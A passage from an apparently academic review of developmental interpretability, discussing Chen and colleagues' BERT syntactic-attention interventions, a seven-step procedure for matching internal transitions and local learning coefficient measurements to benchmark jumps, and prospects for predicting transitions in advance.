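In all three seeds, the attention structure appeared abruptly during a steep drop in the loss. It then levelled off while the loss kept falling, and only later did BLiMP accuracy rise sharply. Chen and colleagues date each change by its point of greatest acceleration, which is the step $t$ at which this quantity is largest:

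$$f(t+\Delta) + f(t-\Delta) - 2f(t)$$

Here $f$ is the score and $\Delta$ is a chosen number of training steps. Almost any curve has a point that meets this definition, so the definition can date a transition but can't establish that one occurred. It also doesn't remove the delay caused by the metric. On the logistic curve, a five-token exact-match score reaches its greatest acceleration $1.9\tau$ after $p$ does, almost the same delay as before.

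Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the measurements with continuous metrics. For grammar, they used the probability of the correct sentence as a share of the pair's total, and for structure, they used the amount of attention on the correct word. Both transitions were still clear. They also remained when the researchers plotted them against the size of the weights or the distance the weights had travelled instead of training steps. The choice of metric or axis is unlikely to have produced the transitions, though the researchers don't report how many steps separate the two transitions under the continuous metrics.

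To test whether the structure matters for grammar, they added a term to the training loss:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i}\ \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is BERT's usual loss, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on the word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention any head gives to the link between two words. A positive $\lambda$ discourages the structure and a negative one encourages it. The results, averaged over three seeds, were:

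| Syntactic attention structure | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Models in which the structure was suppressed throughout training had still not caught up after 300,000 steps, so Barez and colleagues understate the result for these models when they write that suppressing the structure delays the ability. The suppressed models still chose the right sentence in well over half of the pairs, so they had learned some grammar without the structure, and Chen and colleagues go too far in calling it "necessary" for grammatical abilities in general.

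The better evidence about timing comes from temporarily suppressing the structure. Brief suppression made it appear earlier and more strongly. Longer suppression made it appear later and more weakly, and with long enough suppression there was no clear transition. Whenever the researchers changed when the structure appeared, grammatical ability still rose afterward. One would expect this if the ability depends on the structure, but not if each has its own fixed schedule.

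The table also helps answer the objection that falling loss might explain both changes. The models with suppressed structure had a lower loss than those with encouraged structure but scored worse on grammar.

A poor result after an intervention doesn't always mean that the network needed the targeted structure. Grammatically related words are often close together, so the penalty may also have made it harder for the model to use nearby words. Chen and colleagues found that the suppressed models attended less to nearby words, and they acknowledge that their intervention could have affected something closely related to the structure. The timing of an intervention can also hurt performance. Models did worst when the researchers removed the penalty during another transition, which began around step 6,000.

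This experiment also shows that simple correlations can mislead. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the strength of the structure and grammatical accuracy across 25 BERT models trained with different seeds. A researcher with only those finished models might have concluded that the two were unrelated.

The two intervention studies connect structures to abilities, but neither measured the LLC, so they don't connect degeneracy to structures or abilities. Chen and colleagues tracked other measures of complexity, including the squared length of the loss gradient, which rose sharply between the two transitions. An LLC curve for BERT would therefore be hard to interpret, because a large gradient lowers the estimate. The estimated LLC could dip just as the structure formed, even if the degeneracy hadn't changed.

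### A matching procedure

These problems suggest what a convincing match between an internal transition and a benchmark jump would require:

1. **A continuous task score.** Researchers should score the same outputs with the original metric and a continuous one, and use the continuous one to date the jump. They should also compare it with guessing, since a Brier score can improve while a model merely becomes less overconfident.
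2. **Dense checkpoints.** The gap between checkpoints has to be much shorter than the transition. Du and colleagues saved one about every 43 billion tokens. The 2.5-billion-token window in which Olsson and colleagues' induction heads formed would fit into that gap 17 times.
3. **An LLC for the task's own data.** The *refined LLC* can measure one component on one kind of text. For induction, this would mean measuring likely heads on repeated text, with ordinary text as a control. Wang and colleagues report that refined LLC curves for two induction heads reveal in-context learning developing at a different time in each, which a single curve for the whole network could not show. They trust the ranking of such estimates more than the values, so a comparison between heads is safer than a fixed threshold.
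4. **Several seeds.** The researchers should check whether the jump comes earlier in the runs in which the internal transition comes earlier, in addition to whether both always occur.
5. **A stated time window.** They should decide before looking at the task scores how close the two events must be. They can then estimate the rate of chance matches by applying the same window to unrelated tasks.
6. **An intervention.** Advancing, delaying or blocking the structure should do the same to the ability. A control intervention of similar strength on an unrelated structure should leave the timing of the ability alone.
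7. **A prediction made in advance.** Before a new run, the researchers should name the component, the task and the range of training steps, and say what result would count as a failure.

The first two requirements show whether the dates are accurate, and the next three make a chance match less likely. Only an intervention can show that the ability depends on the structure. Making a prediction in advance prevents researchers from choosing the most favourable match afterwards. To apply a successful match to a jump between model sizes, they would still need a way to relate training time to model size, such as by comparing training loss.

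The main studies meet different parts of this standard:

| Requirement | Olsson and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Hoogland and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous task score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dense checkpoints | Only in small models | Partly | Yes |
| LLC for the task's data | No LLC | No LLC | Whole network, training data |
| Several seeds | Many models of different designs | Three | Five |
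| Stated time window | No | No | No |
| Intervention on the structure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prediction in advance | Direction of the effect, not the step | No | No |

None of these studies combines an intervention with LLC measurements. Olsson and colleagues' smeared-key architecture and Hoogland and colleagues' measurements would be easy to combine, since both groups worked with two-layer attention-only transformers. If smeared keys made the LLC rise earlier and in-context learning improve earlier, the evidence linking them would be much stronger than it is now. If in-context learning improved earlier but the timing of the LLC curve didn't change, the original match would look like a coincidence.

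### Predicting a transition in advance

Barez and colleagues call the evidence for the LLC as a detector of transitions "largely retrospective", since nobody has used it to predict a transition before it happened. The evidence for most other internal warning signs is also retrospective. Researchers usually derive progress measures by studying a finished mechanism and then looking for traces of it in earlier checkpoints, so these measures are of little use for an ability that no network has yet acquired. The LLC doesn't require knowledge of the mechanism, which is a good reason to test it on new runs.

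Predictions of this kind are possible without the LLC. Varma and co-authors explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. From this mechanistic theory they predicted two new effects, then confirmed them in small networks. One was *ungrokking*, in which a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising when it continues training on too little data.

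Researchers have also used outputs to forecast the abilities of language models. Snell and co-authors found that *fine-tuning*, or further training on a particular task, makes the ability to do that task appear in less capable models than it would otherwise. By measuring how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, they could use small models to predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation. An LLC forecast would have to do better than this, or give warning of abilities for which nobody has a suitable test.

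A dip in the LLC doesn't always mean that in-context learning will soon improve. In Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer model, the LLC dipped just before induction heads formed, and the same stages appeared with all five seeds. But the LLC also fell in their one-layer model, between steps 400 and 900, although a one-layer transformer of this kind can't form an induction circuit. A useful rule for predicting improvements would have to distinguish the two dips before the outcome is known, perhaps by using refined LLCs to find out which heads are changing and on what text.
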